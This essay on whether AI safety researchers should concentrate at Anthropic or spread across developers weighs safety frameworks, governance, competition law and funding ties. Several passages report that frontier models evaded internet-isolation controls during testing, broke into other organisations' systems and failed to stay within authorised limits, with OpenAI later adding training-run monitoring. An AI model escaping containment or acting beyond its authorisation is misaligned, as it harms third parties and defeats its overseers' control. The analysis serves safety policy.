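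OpenAI's framework is the best evidence that other developers copied Anthropic, because it came before the Seoul promises and the Californian law. Later frameworks are much weaker evidence. But even OpenAI could have been responding to METR and the British government. It probably helped that Anthropic had shown the idea was workable, but an outside body may deserve as much credit.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks also shows that companies were less likely to adopt the parts that could delay their products or reveal more danger than they expected. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models and some form of oversight, and eleven cover the protection of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to tests that draw out everything a model can do.

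*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent. This is three times the median, which was therefore about 18 per cent. The typical company had taken up perhaps a third of what it could freely copy, and it may have developed some of that third independently. The scores rate documents and don't measure safety, but the gap suggests that when one developer writes a good policy, its rivals adopt only part of it.

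The copying also didn't reach many of the companies that worry people most. Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of those had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing comparable, including the French company Mistral and all three Chinese signatories: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, the Chinese developers with models close to the frontier in July 2026, weren't among the twenty. If safety depends on the least careful developer, a policy that spreads mainly among companies already willing to make promises doesn't help much.

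### Whether the promises lasted

OpenAI originally said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. The Decoder described a narrower change, under which OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment didn't raise the overall level of risk.

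Anthropic already had a clause like this. Williams and Freund explain that the second version of its policy, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. So a careful company's rules may encourage others to be careful, but a careless company's release can also allow careful companies to relax their safeguards.

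Even when a safety commitment remains in a developer's written policy, people can disagree about what it requires. Fortune (2026) described a dispute from that February, when safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. Because employees decide what a policy requires at the time of a release, a company that copies a rival's policy gains little unless it also has people who would argue for a strict reading.

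The same month, Anthropic rewrote its own policy and dropped its pledge to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned its commitment to protect model weights against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also added regular public reports on risk, but Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

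Google DeepMind did the opposite two months later. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes how the company now starts assessing some risks before they reach a critical level and has raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats and well-resourced non-state attackers. One company's behaviour over two months is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that other developers simply follow Anthropic, whether it tightens or loosens its safety rules. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to OpenAI's own security incident and to the capabilities of its next model.

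Anthropic's policy now includes a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it works better and the cost is comparable. A researcher who develops a better safeguard at Google DeepMind could improve Anthropic's models as well. Williams and Freund urged other companies to promise the same. Unless they do, safeguards are more likely to spread to Anthropic than from it, which is a reason for safety researchers to work elsewhere.

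### What the developers publish

Delaney and colleagues looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a public archive of research papers, where they looked for certain words in the titles. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's site or if its first author worked there. They put each of the 80 papers they found into the single category that fitted best:

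| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour in unusual situations or under attack | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or aims | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safer alternatives to current kinds of AI | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building small misbehaving models to study | 1 |
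| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Keeping control of a model that may be hostile | 0 |

The first two topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. All three companies had reason to improve human feedback, so an extra researcher on that topic was more likely to duplicate a competitor's work than to fill a gap. Anthropic produced most of the papers on the inner workings of models. The mapping suggests this may reflect the company's own history and values more than any general commercial incentive. Other developers can read those papers for free, so they benefit from Anthropic's unusual interest if the work is useful.

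These counts measure publications more reliably than they measure how much work the companies did. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may hold back results that would help competitors, foreign governments or people trying to defeat their safeguards. Research on resisting attacks is especially likely to stay secret. The search also missed relevant Google DeepMind papers on interactions between AI systems, some because the first author worked elsewhere and others because of their titles.

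Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would have little reason to do more work on interactions between systems, safer alternatives to current AI, or small misbehaving models. The prediction about small misbehaving models now looks wrong, because Anthropic has since published more work on them, including an open copy of one for outsiders to study.

A later count measured what share of the three companies' publications concerned safety. It covered 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers since 2023. A language model judged from the titles which ones concerned safety. Anthropic's share fell over time, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. But the 90 per cent confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data were too imprecise to rank the companies.

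The count also had more basic problems. It left out a separate Anthropic website that carries much of the company's safety research. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers its safety share. None of the three publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. So Anthropic's falling share may just mean it now writes more about its products.

Neither count measures whether another company used the research. Comparing how freely each company lets its staff publish may be a better way to judge how much its work helps the others. Carlini left Google DeepMind partly over its restrictions on publishing, and other safety researchers there have reported that permission is getting harder to obtain. A researcher who develops methods for everyone to use should probably choose an employer that will let them publish over one that is slightly more likely to lead.

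### Testing each other's models

Developers can also help one another directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. A developer's own tests may miss some problems, and a rival's tests are less likely to miss the same ones. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, welcomes the exchange but points out that it covered only models that were already public. A rival that finds a problem at that stage can report it, but too late to prevent the release.

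The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, provides a more permanent channel. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, one of the five American developers with the most computing power, isn't on the list. The Forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information, although few details of how this works are public.

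Companies that want to go further have to consider American competition law. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research would probably be legal under this second approach.

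A joint pause is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead works through four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- If each company pauses on its own initiative, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If they sign a contract to pause together, a court might condemn it without considering the benefits.
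- If each makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, and must pause when any company's model fails, they would have a somewhat better defence.
- If a law requires them to pause, they are safe.

The same problem could affect OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a careful project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Backers of one careful leader might see this as the kind of concentration they want. Felstead suggests that stopping alone would be lawful, but that arranging to help a competitor might count as an agreement to restrict output. The charter also doesn't define a careful project or say how close to AGI it must be, so OpenAI can decide for itself whether the promise applies.

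Uncertainty about competition law can discourage even lawful cooperation. In December 2024 the American competition authorities withdrew guidelines that had explained since 2000 how they judged collaboration between competitors. Private parties can also sue, so reassurance from the government doesn't remove all the risk. Felstead proposes an exemption for sharing information about the dangers of frontier models, based on one that Congress created for cybersecurity threats in 2015. An existing law guarantees joint research the more lenient kind of scrutiny and can limit damages, but it excludes agreements to restrict output.

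Competition law therefore obstructs coordination most in decisions to slow down, where one developer's safety work already helps the others least. It is less of an excuse for keeping test results and incident reports secret. Commercial caution probably explains more of that secrecy, since a company that gives competitors early access to a model also reveals what it is about to sell.

### Failures with a common cause

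Events in 2026 gave some indication of how well this sharing had worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during security tests in July, its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. Axios reports that models from other frontier developers had also escaped their safeguards during testing. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed unauthorised actions by their models that year, and some of the developers involved had used the same contractor.

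Anthropic had this kind of lapse despite its reputation for care, so such a reputation isn't enough protection. The disclosures can't show which company is safest, because the companies differ in how much they test and how openly they report problems. But they show that caution about releasing models doesn't guarantee caution in handling them before release. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic a year earlier could not have caught OpenAI's July problem, because it covered public models and the problem was mainly caused by an internal research model.

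Rivals can learn freely from OpenAI's account, but acting on it takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 per cent more computing power. Shulman calculates that needing a fifth more computing power sets a developer back about seven weeks. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in July was less than three weeks, so if only the leader adopted such monitoring, it could lose first place.

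A shared contractor is a different problem, because spreading researchers over several companies may not fix it. Suppose each of four developers has a 10 per cent chance of a serious lapse in a given year. The table compares two cases. In the first, the causes are separate. In the second, a single shared cause, with a 5 per cent chance of occurring, accounts for half of each developer's risk. The last two rows start from the second case.

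| Situation | At least one developer lapses | All four lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 34% | 0.01% |
| Half of each developer's risk shared | 23% | 5% |
| Shared cause removed | 19% | Under 0.001% |
| One developer's own causes removed | 19% | 5% |

A shared cause makes a lapse at any of the four companies less likely but a lapse at all of them far more likely. This matters most to anyone hoping that one sound developer could check or contain the others. Removing the shared cause lowers the chance of any lapse by about as much as removing every internal cause at one developer. But it prevents nearly four times as many lapses on average, because it protects all four companies, and it nearly eliminates the chance of all four failing together. Even if researchers at all four companies removed every internal cause, the 5 per cent chance of a joint failure would remain. Somebody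 has to work on problems at the contractor, or in whatever software and testing methods the companies have in common, and who employs that person matters less than whether the companies will share what they know.

### Who has to be on the spot

Little is lost if the researchers who develop training methods, tests and model policies all work at one developer, provided they can publish. But staff who secure model weights, monitor training runs or argue over a release have to work at the company concerned. If Anthropic employed all of them, no one at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do those jobs with the same concern about catastrophe.

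Someone at each company also has to read the published work, adapt it to different models and convince managers that it is worth using. A small team might make a large difference. In the earlier example of a hundred researchers and three developers, with k at 20 and a transfer of only 0.1, sending everyone to the favourite is worth 0.69 and spreading them over all three is worth 0.87. If five people at each of the two rivals could raise transfer to 0.5 by putting the favourite's research to use, leaving the other 90 at the favourite would be worth 0.96. Nobody has measured how much such a team can achieve, and it would achieve little at a company whose managers ignored it. But if the guess of 0.5 is even roughly right, most researchers can work at one developer as long as the others each have a few people able to use what they produce.

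## Whether the chosen developer will stay careful

A safety team can achieve little at a company whose managers ignore it, and managers who listen today may be gone in five years. Backers who correctly predict which developer will lead could therefore still be wrong about how it will behave. New owners or a rival's success can also change its behaviour, often after backers have committed staff and money.

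Even a small yearly risk adds up over a decade. Suppose a careful company has a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming careless, and never recovers. Suppose also, as in the earlier ten-year calculation, that the leader has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing first place. If the two risks are unrelated, the chances for a company that is both careful and ahead today are:

| | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
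|---|---|---|---|
| Still careful | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| Leading | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| Both | 39% | 23% | 9% |

A careless company can also become careful again. If the chance of that is 10 per cent each year, the chance that today's careful company is careful in ten years rises from 35 to 55 per cent. Nobody knows the real rates, but the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of what makes a company more careful or less.

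### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member.

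The funder expected far more benefit from this partnership than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. The funder also hoped to learn more about the field, meet its best researchers and make safety work more respectable.

It gave several reasons for making the grant so large. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on risk. It also distrusted ten-year plans, so it valued a close relationship with OpenAI more than any single line of research.

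When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might prove dangerous. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was funding OpenAI and knew of no clear disagreement between them, but it expected that some might arise. It planned informal yearly reviews and a fuller one after three years, when it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk or was becoming one with the partnership's help.

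The funder also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates, so employees of one candidate had helped to assess it. Disclosing this conflict of interest was no substitute for an independent assessment, even though the advisers' assessment turned out well.

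### Objections at the time

Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would do harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If it did, OpenAI would draw DeepMind into a race, when DeepMind might otherwise have used its comfortable lead to check its work. OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would also help less careful groups catch up. If the research did not lead towards superintelligence, OpenAI would still attract money and talent that could have gone to groups working directly on alignment. The grant to OpenAI was larger than the funder's recent grants to four safety organisations combined.

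Weeks later Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the funder had really exchanged its endorsement, rather than its money, for the seat. The grant was only about 3 per cent of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have, so he inferred that OpenAI wanted something other than money. He worried that people looking for a way to help with AI safety would later see OpenAI among the funder's grants and conclude that experts approved of it.

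Some readers thought he had misunderstood the field. One pointed out that Facebook and Google Brain were doing similar research before OpenAI existed, so there had never been a race between only two organisations. Another thought that DeepMind's victory over a Go champion had done far more to start a race, because it had alarmed governments in Asia. A third expected people to take warnings about AI more seriously if they came from an organisation that was also good at building it.

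Readers also questioned his claim about endorsement. OpenAI had famous founders and could already hire the people it wanted, so it may not have needed a funder's approval. And since its backers had only pledged the $1 billion, $30 million in cash might have mattered more to it than a 3 per cent share normally would. Hoffman replied that if the money did matter, the grant had helped expand an organisation that was making AI more dangerous. Anyone who buys influence at a developer faces this problem, because a sum large enough to matter to the company will also help it build more powerful models.

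Hoffman thought OpenAI's research was probably not on the path to superintelligence. That looks doubtful now, and events have supported his warning about a race more than his warning about a distraction. ChatGPT intensified competition among the largest technology companies, although another company might have released something similar a little later.

Defenders of the grant have since argued that it made little difference to OpenAI's growth, because OpenAI already existed and, without the grant, would probably have raised money from other donors or created its for-profit arm before 2019. A critic answered that advanced research depends partly on luck, so extra money buys extra chances of a breakthrough. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of success. If OpenAI could already afford 100 experiments, the grant would raise its chance of at least one success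 from 63 to 73 per cent. If it could already afford 500, the grant would raise that chance by only about 0.2 percentage points. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much other money OpenAI could have raised.

### What became of OpenAI

Christiano and the Amodeis, the people the funder knew best at OpenAI, had left within four years. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders were worried that OpenAI was not on course to develop AI safely. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, so the partnership's most direct means of influence lasted about four years.

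In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, a director who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, voted to remove him. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many employees expected to sell shares soon and stood to lose money if OpenAI fell apart. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and two other directors who had voted against him then left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the employees and Microsoft could have rebuilt much of the company without it.

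Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a for-profit company controlled by a foundation that owned about a quarter of it.

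OpenAI's record on caution in 2026 is mixed. After its models broke into another company's systems in July, it paused some training for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), postponed its largest planned training run until late August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

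These delays are better evidence of care than a written promise, because delaying while rivals kept selling had a commercial cost. But OpenAI acted only after its models had caused harm or escaped its controls. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after shelving the earlier model, and outsiders have little way of knowing whether that was long enough to fix the problem.

### Whether the grant made OpenAI safer

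Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter, since no rival has spent as long at the top of Epoch AI's index. But OpenAI's time at the top doesn't show that the grant made it any more careful, which was the grant's purpose.

There is little public evidence that Karnofsky's seat on the board made OpenAI more careful. Defenders say he made room on the board for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but they admit it is hard to show how a board would have acted without one of its members. He may have influenced the 2018 charter, which dates from his time on the board and in which OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was close to AGI.

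OpenAI's best-known safety research is weak evidence that the grant helped. The paper on learning from human feedback came out in June 2017, three months after the funder announced its decision, so most of the work must already have been under way. Amodei and Christiano, who both worked on it, had joined OpenAI before Karnofsky did.

The events of 2023 can support either side. Directors who cared about oversight still had enough votes to dismiss the chief executive more than six years after the grant, but this power had little effect once the staff opposed them.

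OpenAI's later failures don't prove that the grant was harmful either. Without it, OpenAI might have behaved worse, or grown a little more slowly. Judging the grant fairly would require comparing any improvement in OpenAI's decisions with how the money affected its growth, how the endorsement affected other people's choices, and what $30 million could have achieved elsewhere. Nobody has published good estimates of these.

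A funder that takes a board seat today could at least collect better evidence about whether the developer stays careful. Before each important decision, the director it appoints could write down what the managers intend to do, and afterwards record what they did and the reasons for any change. The company might insist on keeping the notes confidential, but when deciding whether to renew its funding, the funder would know more than the public knows about Karnofsky's years on the board.

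### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's founders left a company they thought was becoming less careful, and critics now say Anthropic is becoming less careful too. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the dangers of its next models. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a weaker one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

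Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, and the models of competition discussed earlier give it some support. But under the new policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If its lead of under three weeks in July 2026 doesn't count, the policy would not have required it to pause that summer, however dangerous its next model was.

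The timing makes the change more worrying for backers. In 2023 no model was close to needing the strictest safeguards, so Anthropic had to do little to keep the pledge. The company dropped it when keeping it might have become much harder. Some researchers had joined partly because of the pledge, and they could not have recovered the years they had spent there by leaving.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking an older assurance. Some early supporters say its leaders gave them the impression that the company would stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus surpassed GPT-4, the previous leader. Anthropic staff have denied ever making such a commitment. Whoever is right, people who rely on a private impression have no written commitment they can hold a company to.

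Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm. The lawsuit doesn't help much in choosing among developers, because the coalition makes the same allegation against several of them.

Amodei answered some of these doubts in a message on the day Anthropic listed its shares. He promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" and will take as long as it needs to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had made pausing conditional on its position in the race.

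Anthropic's actions are more persuasive. In the same month that it dropped the pledge, it refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, despite heavy pressure from the Pentagon. In August it explained that, after its models breached three organisations, it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September it committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

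Anthropic has paused some work even though its rewritten policy no longer requires it to pause when it has no clear lead. The rewrite may have changed Anthropic's behaviour less than it changed what outsiders can count on. OpenAI also paused training in the summer of 2026 and soon agreed to match the promise about evaluators. It is hard to tell which company was more careful from their actions between July and September of that year alone.

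### Who can stop Anthropic

If a company can change its promises, backers may look for someone who can enforce them. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It warned investors in its share prospectus that this duty might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said some investors might value the shares less as a result. But the law mainly permits directors to put safety first, and only shareholders can sue if the directors fail to balance these interests.

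Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes how the company divided power among its owners when it listed:

| Who | Power |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| The seven founders | Hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters |
| Public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9% |

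Public investors therefore can't force Anthropic to drop its safety work by outvoting the founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint 50.1 per cent, so if a simple majority of founders is enough, four of them can decide most questions put to shareholders.

The trust has less direct power over the managers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself and would have to appoint directors willing to do so. In early October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the trust's four seats on the board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including both Amodeis. If the two groups had disagreed over a dangerous release, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie.

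The trust agreement is not public, so backers who treat the trust as the main safeguard are relying on rules they haven't read. Outsiders don't know how shareholders might dissolve the trust, though loops presumes that some large majority could do it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque, but notes that it can block some company decisions.

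Other arrangements leave the founders close to the people who oversee them. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic uses an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year. This would make a hostile takeover harder, but it would also slow shareholders who wanted to remove careless directors.

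The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined the trust in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Some of that pressure comes from Anthropic's finances. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it to generate spare cash over a full year until 2030. Until then, a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money for computing power. But the $79 billion Anthropic received from the listing might let it survive a delay that would ruin a poorer company.

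OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 even though they could dismiss the chief executive themselves. Anthropic's trustees would face similar opposition. Many of the company's 5,300 employees own shares, and it depends on its business partners Amazon and Google, which also own nearly 15 and about 13 per cent of it. The trust may work well against an outside buyer or impatient shareholders, but restraining the company would be much harder if the founders and most of the staff had sincerely persuaded themselves that they had to keep racing.

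### When the money depends on the same company

Anthropic's listing has also made it a major source of charitable money. It sold shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 the next day but closed at $87.64 on 23 November, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that they fell below the $83 offer price on 24 November.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) shows how much charitable giving depends on the share price. TechCrunch had valued the commitments of Anthropic and its employees at $156 billion when the price was about $95. At $87.64 they were worth about $144 billion, and at the offer price they would be worth $136 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes their value by about $1.6 billion.

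About half of this is in a new fund that Anthropic owns. The company put 5 per cent of its shares into the fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time the company's value rises by half over a set baseline. The fund might give to traditional charities, or directly to particular groups of people. Most of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company, so outside safety groups can't assume that much of the fund will reach them.

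The rest comes from employees, who have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and from the company, which will add up to three shares for each one they give. Canelakes notes that most of these employees must wait up to 180 days before selling. Until then they can't protect their gifts by exchanging the shares for something safer.

The founders have separately pledged 80 per cent of their shares, but they can withdraw these pledges. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the offer price. Each founder owns about 243 million shares, so one who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion in shares. The pledge greatly reduces a founder's financial interest in Anthropic's success, but a founder deciding whether to delay a product would still have a great deal of money at stake.

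Generosity also creates pressure to keep the share price high. If a pause cut the share price by a tenth from $87.64, the donations committed by the company and its employees would lose about $14 billion in value, and the founders' pledges would lose nearly $12 billion more. An employee who wanted nothing for themselves might still oppose the pause for the sake of the people those donations could help.

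The largest established funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), has also had financial ties to Anthropic through its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who were early investors. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that they moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. But if the non-profit keeps the shares, how much it can give away will still depend on Anthropic's value.

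Safety work could suffer several losses at once. Suppose a donor supports 50 units of safety work inside Anthropic and uses Anthropic shares to pay for 50 units outside it. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance of a company failure that makes the inside work worthless and cuts the value of the shares by 60 per cent, which would reduce the outside work to 20 units. If the donor paid for the outside work from an unrelated investment with the same risk, the average amount of work would still be 84 units, but the chance of both losses would be 4 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

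The link can do harm even though the average is unchanged, because outside work is probably more valuable when the inside work has failed. If it is worth twice as much in that case, the donor achieves 88 units on average with Anthropic shares and about 93 with the unrelated investment. Even someone who cares only about the average therefore has a reason to spread the sources of funding.

Even if Anthropic doesn't collapse, it could become careless while remaining very profitable. Safety groups would then have plenty of money, but many of their donors would have reasons to think well of the company. The people who know most about it might also be its current or former employees, or their friends and spouses. Even if all these people are honest, the community could notice a problem too late. If they all rely on the same few people for their opinion of Anthropic, a hundred approving judgements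 may be little more informative than one.

In the Associated Press article that KSL carried, Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare charity, said that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their donations, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Many learned this in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed and charities lost grants they had been counting on. Anthropic is a very different business, but a charity that hired staff because it had been promised shares would face the same problem if their value fell sharply.

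Donors can reduce the risk by selling some shares once the restrictions end and diversifying their investments. That protects their budgets, but a group that criticises Anthropic could still lose its next grant if the donors remain loyal to the company. Organisations that test Anthropic's models or campaign against them therefore need money from people with no stake in the company, or enough cash in advance to keep operating if donors with a stake stop funding them.

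## Whether safety researchers should gather or spread out

Donors can divide their money among many organisations, but a researcher usually works for one employer at a time. In late 2024, Mark Xu argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that too many of the people worried about AI were choosing to work at Anthropic.

Xu wanted Google DeepMind to have a strong safety department because it might build the most capable models. Anthropic had a stronger safety culture, so the average safety researcher would enjoy working there more. Xu suspected that this drew too many people to Anthropic, including some who could do more good elsewhere. Google DeepMind had also only recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, which may have added to the imbalance. Xu had heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, though he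 had no first-hand evidence.

Xu accepted that a researcher at Google DeepMind might get less done because safety work there involved more internal politics. But this matters most if researchers do good mainly through their research, which he didn't find very plausible. He seems to have put more weight on what safety staff do for the rest of the company.

Two years later, Anthropic still rents its computing power. When Epoch AI compared job postings, OpenAI was advertising 21 jobs in custom chips, while Anthropic had no chip programme of its own. Xu feared that a supplier such as Amazon would become a competitor. That seems less likely now, because Amazon would be damaging its large stake in Anthropic. Anthropic also has the money from its share listing to pay other suppliers.

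His guess about the strongest models was right for part of autumn 2026, when Google had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for the lead. In his newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and three points behind on Artificial Analysis. The Bay Area team is no longer new, so location is now a weaker reason to overlook Google DeepMind.

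### Where safety researchers work

Whether Anthropic has too many safety researchers depends partly on how many it has, and the public counts disagree. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on understanding how models work inside. Olson used a much wider definition in March 2026, explained in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for her and found 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at four developers. Of these, 119 were at Anthropic. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which leaves about 50 for Google DeepMind.

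| Company | Technical safety staff (2025 count) | All safety staff (2026 count) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | About 50 |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Meta | 5 | Not counted |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |

Of the three largest safety teams, OpenAI's is the smallest in one count and the largest in the other. Hiring may explain some of this difference, but the definitions probably explain more. Glass.ai included people who protect users' mental health, participants in bug bounty programs, and temporary fellows. OpenAI runs a very popular chatbot, so many of its 200 safety staff may work on everyday harms rather than catastrophic ones.

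Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all told Olson the figures were too low, but none would supply better ones. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work. One reader of the 2025 count noticed that its estimates for past years kept rising as missed people were found, and inferred that the latest total might be short by a third to a half.

Anthropic employs nearly half of the three companies' safety staff in the narrow count and about a third in the wide one. If returns are logarithmic, someone who gives Anthropic the roughly 29 per cent chance worked out earlier would want about 29 per cent of the researchers to work there. Anthropic's share is well above that in the narrow count, which supports Xu, but only slightly above it in the wide count, which barely does.

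Moves between companies are even harder to measure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some top engineers, and named Leike and two former Google researchers, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby. It also reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to agreements not to join a rival for six to 12 months. A researcher who expects decisive AI systems within three years could lose a third of that time by joining DeepMind and then deciding to move to a rival.

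There seems to be no public count of safety researchers who change employers, and a few well-known cases aren't enough to tell which way most are moving. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* archives job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI daily, but one posting may lead to ten hires or none. Some of the best-known departures of 2026, including Coxon's, were protests against the industry rather than moves to a more careful company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes another such protest, by an engineer who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

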